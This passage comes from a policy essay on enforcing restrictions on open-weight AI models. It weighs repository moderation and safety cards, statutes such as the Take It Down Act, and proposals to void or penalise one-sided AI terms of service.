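Chae and colleagues also propose enforcement outside the courts. Repositories would make people acknowledge the safety information before downloading a model, and could hide or remove models repeatedly linked to misuse. Users would report violations. Developers with good records would receive badges and rank higher in search results.

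None of these measures requires rights in the weights. But Chae and colleagues don't say who would pay for the moderators or what would persuade repositories to act against popular models.

The safety card has a different weakness, since developers would write their own. A company could report only flattering tests, and Mara might not write a card at all. Chae and colleagues suggest outside audits and checks by repositories. They also propose comparing misuse of models with and without good documentation, which would help show whether documentation reduces harm. Until someone makes that comparison, the strongest argument for the cards is that they would help honest companies choose a suitable model at a fairly low cost.

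### Statutes instead of private terms

Henderson and Lemley want legislatures to decide which uses of AI are harmful and to prohibit them directly. They advise developers to focus more on technical safeguards and less on licence terms, and policymakers to treat promises of private enforcement "with a grain of salt" until a court has tested one. They are "of two minds" about this, because if the terms are unenforceable, bans on rival models fail, but bans on harassment fail too.

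A statute avoids most of the legal problems that licences have. It applies to Mara, Quill and Dan whether or not they agreed to anything, and nobody has to prove ownership of the weights. Public authorities can bring cases with public money. A prosecutor who charges someone with making sexual images of children doesn't need to know which model the person used. The US Congress passed the Take It Down Act in 2025, which prohibits publishing intimate images of people without their consent, including artificial ones.

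Schmit and Wagner object that AI changes faster than the law can. California's act gives them some support. Its sponsor explained in 2026 that the technology for labelling content had changed and the 2024 text no longer described it accurately. But the legislature corrected the act, and the Senate approved the new bill by 33 votes to 1. Licences can also become outdated, and a developer can't easily change the terms for people who already have the weights. A general law against harassment or fraud doesn't need updating with each new model.

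Statutes are less suited to dangers specific to one model, such as the weather model that predicts badly outside its own region. A clear warning in a safety card would probably help more than a licence term, because most people who misuse such a model do so by mistake.

Laws also stop at borders, and public authorities can't pursue every case. The California act doesn't let a private person sue, so a woman who appears in a fake image made with Kestrel-Plain would have to persuade an official to act or find another law to sue under. Some statutes let victims sue, which can greatly increase enforcement. *The Terms and Conditions of Generative AI* (Newman and Sawicki, 2026) gives the example of US competition law, under which private parties usually file hundreds of cases a year and federal agencies at most a few dozen.

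### Voiding and penalising one-sided terms

Companies can weaken statutes that depend on private lawsuits by using contracts to make suing harder. Newman and Sawicki studied the terms for 86 generative AI tools and found that 51% required users to take disputes to arbitration instead of court, and 47% barred them from joining a class action, in which many people sue together. Most also limited the damages a user could recover and let the company change the terms at any time. Almost all required users to compensate the provider for certain claims, such as claims that a user's content infringed someone's copyright.

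Newman and Sawicki argue that lawmakers should make some of these terms void. They doubt that clearer notices would help, and cite a study in which only 0.2% of internet users followed links to a company's terms. Declaring a term void may not be enough, since people who don't know the law may still obey it. They therefore suggest penalties, in some circumstances, for companies that use such terms, especially companies that combine several.

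The study covers the terms people accept when they use AI tools, not licences for weights, but its argument also applies to some of those licences. If the law only made a doubtful term void, a small project might still give in to a letter citing the term, as Heretic gave in to Meta's notice. A penalty would make companies think harder before including the term.

Chae and colleagues' revised Apache licence shows that even a proposal meant to improve safety can include one-sided terms. It disclaims the developer's liability for claims about the training data and requires users to compensate the developer for certain claims arising from where they use the model. A hobbyist who downloaded the model could have to pay a company's legal fees over data the company chose. The compensation requirement does nothing to stop misuse, and a legislature could void it without weakening the bans on harmful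 uses.

Public authorities would enforce Newman and Sawicki's proposals at public expense, and the authorities' power wouldn't depend on who owned the weights. But lawmakers would have to choose carefully which terms to void or penalise. If weights have no protection, a developer's only claim is often in contract, so a law that voided every restriction in a standard licence would end even its claim against Mara. A penalty for including any term that later proved unenforceable would also be risky, because nobody yet knows which use restrictions US courts will uphold. Developers might respond by deleting the ban on harassment along with the ban on training rival models.
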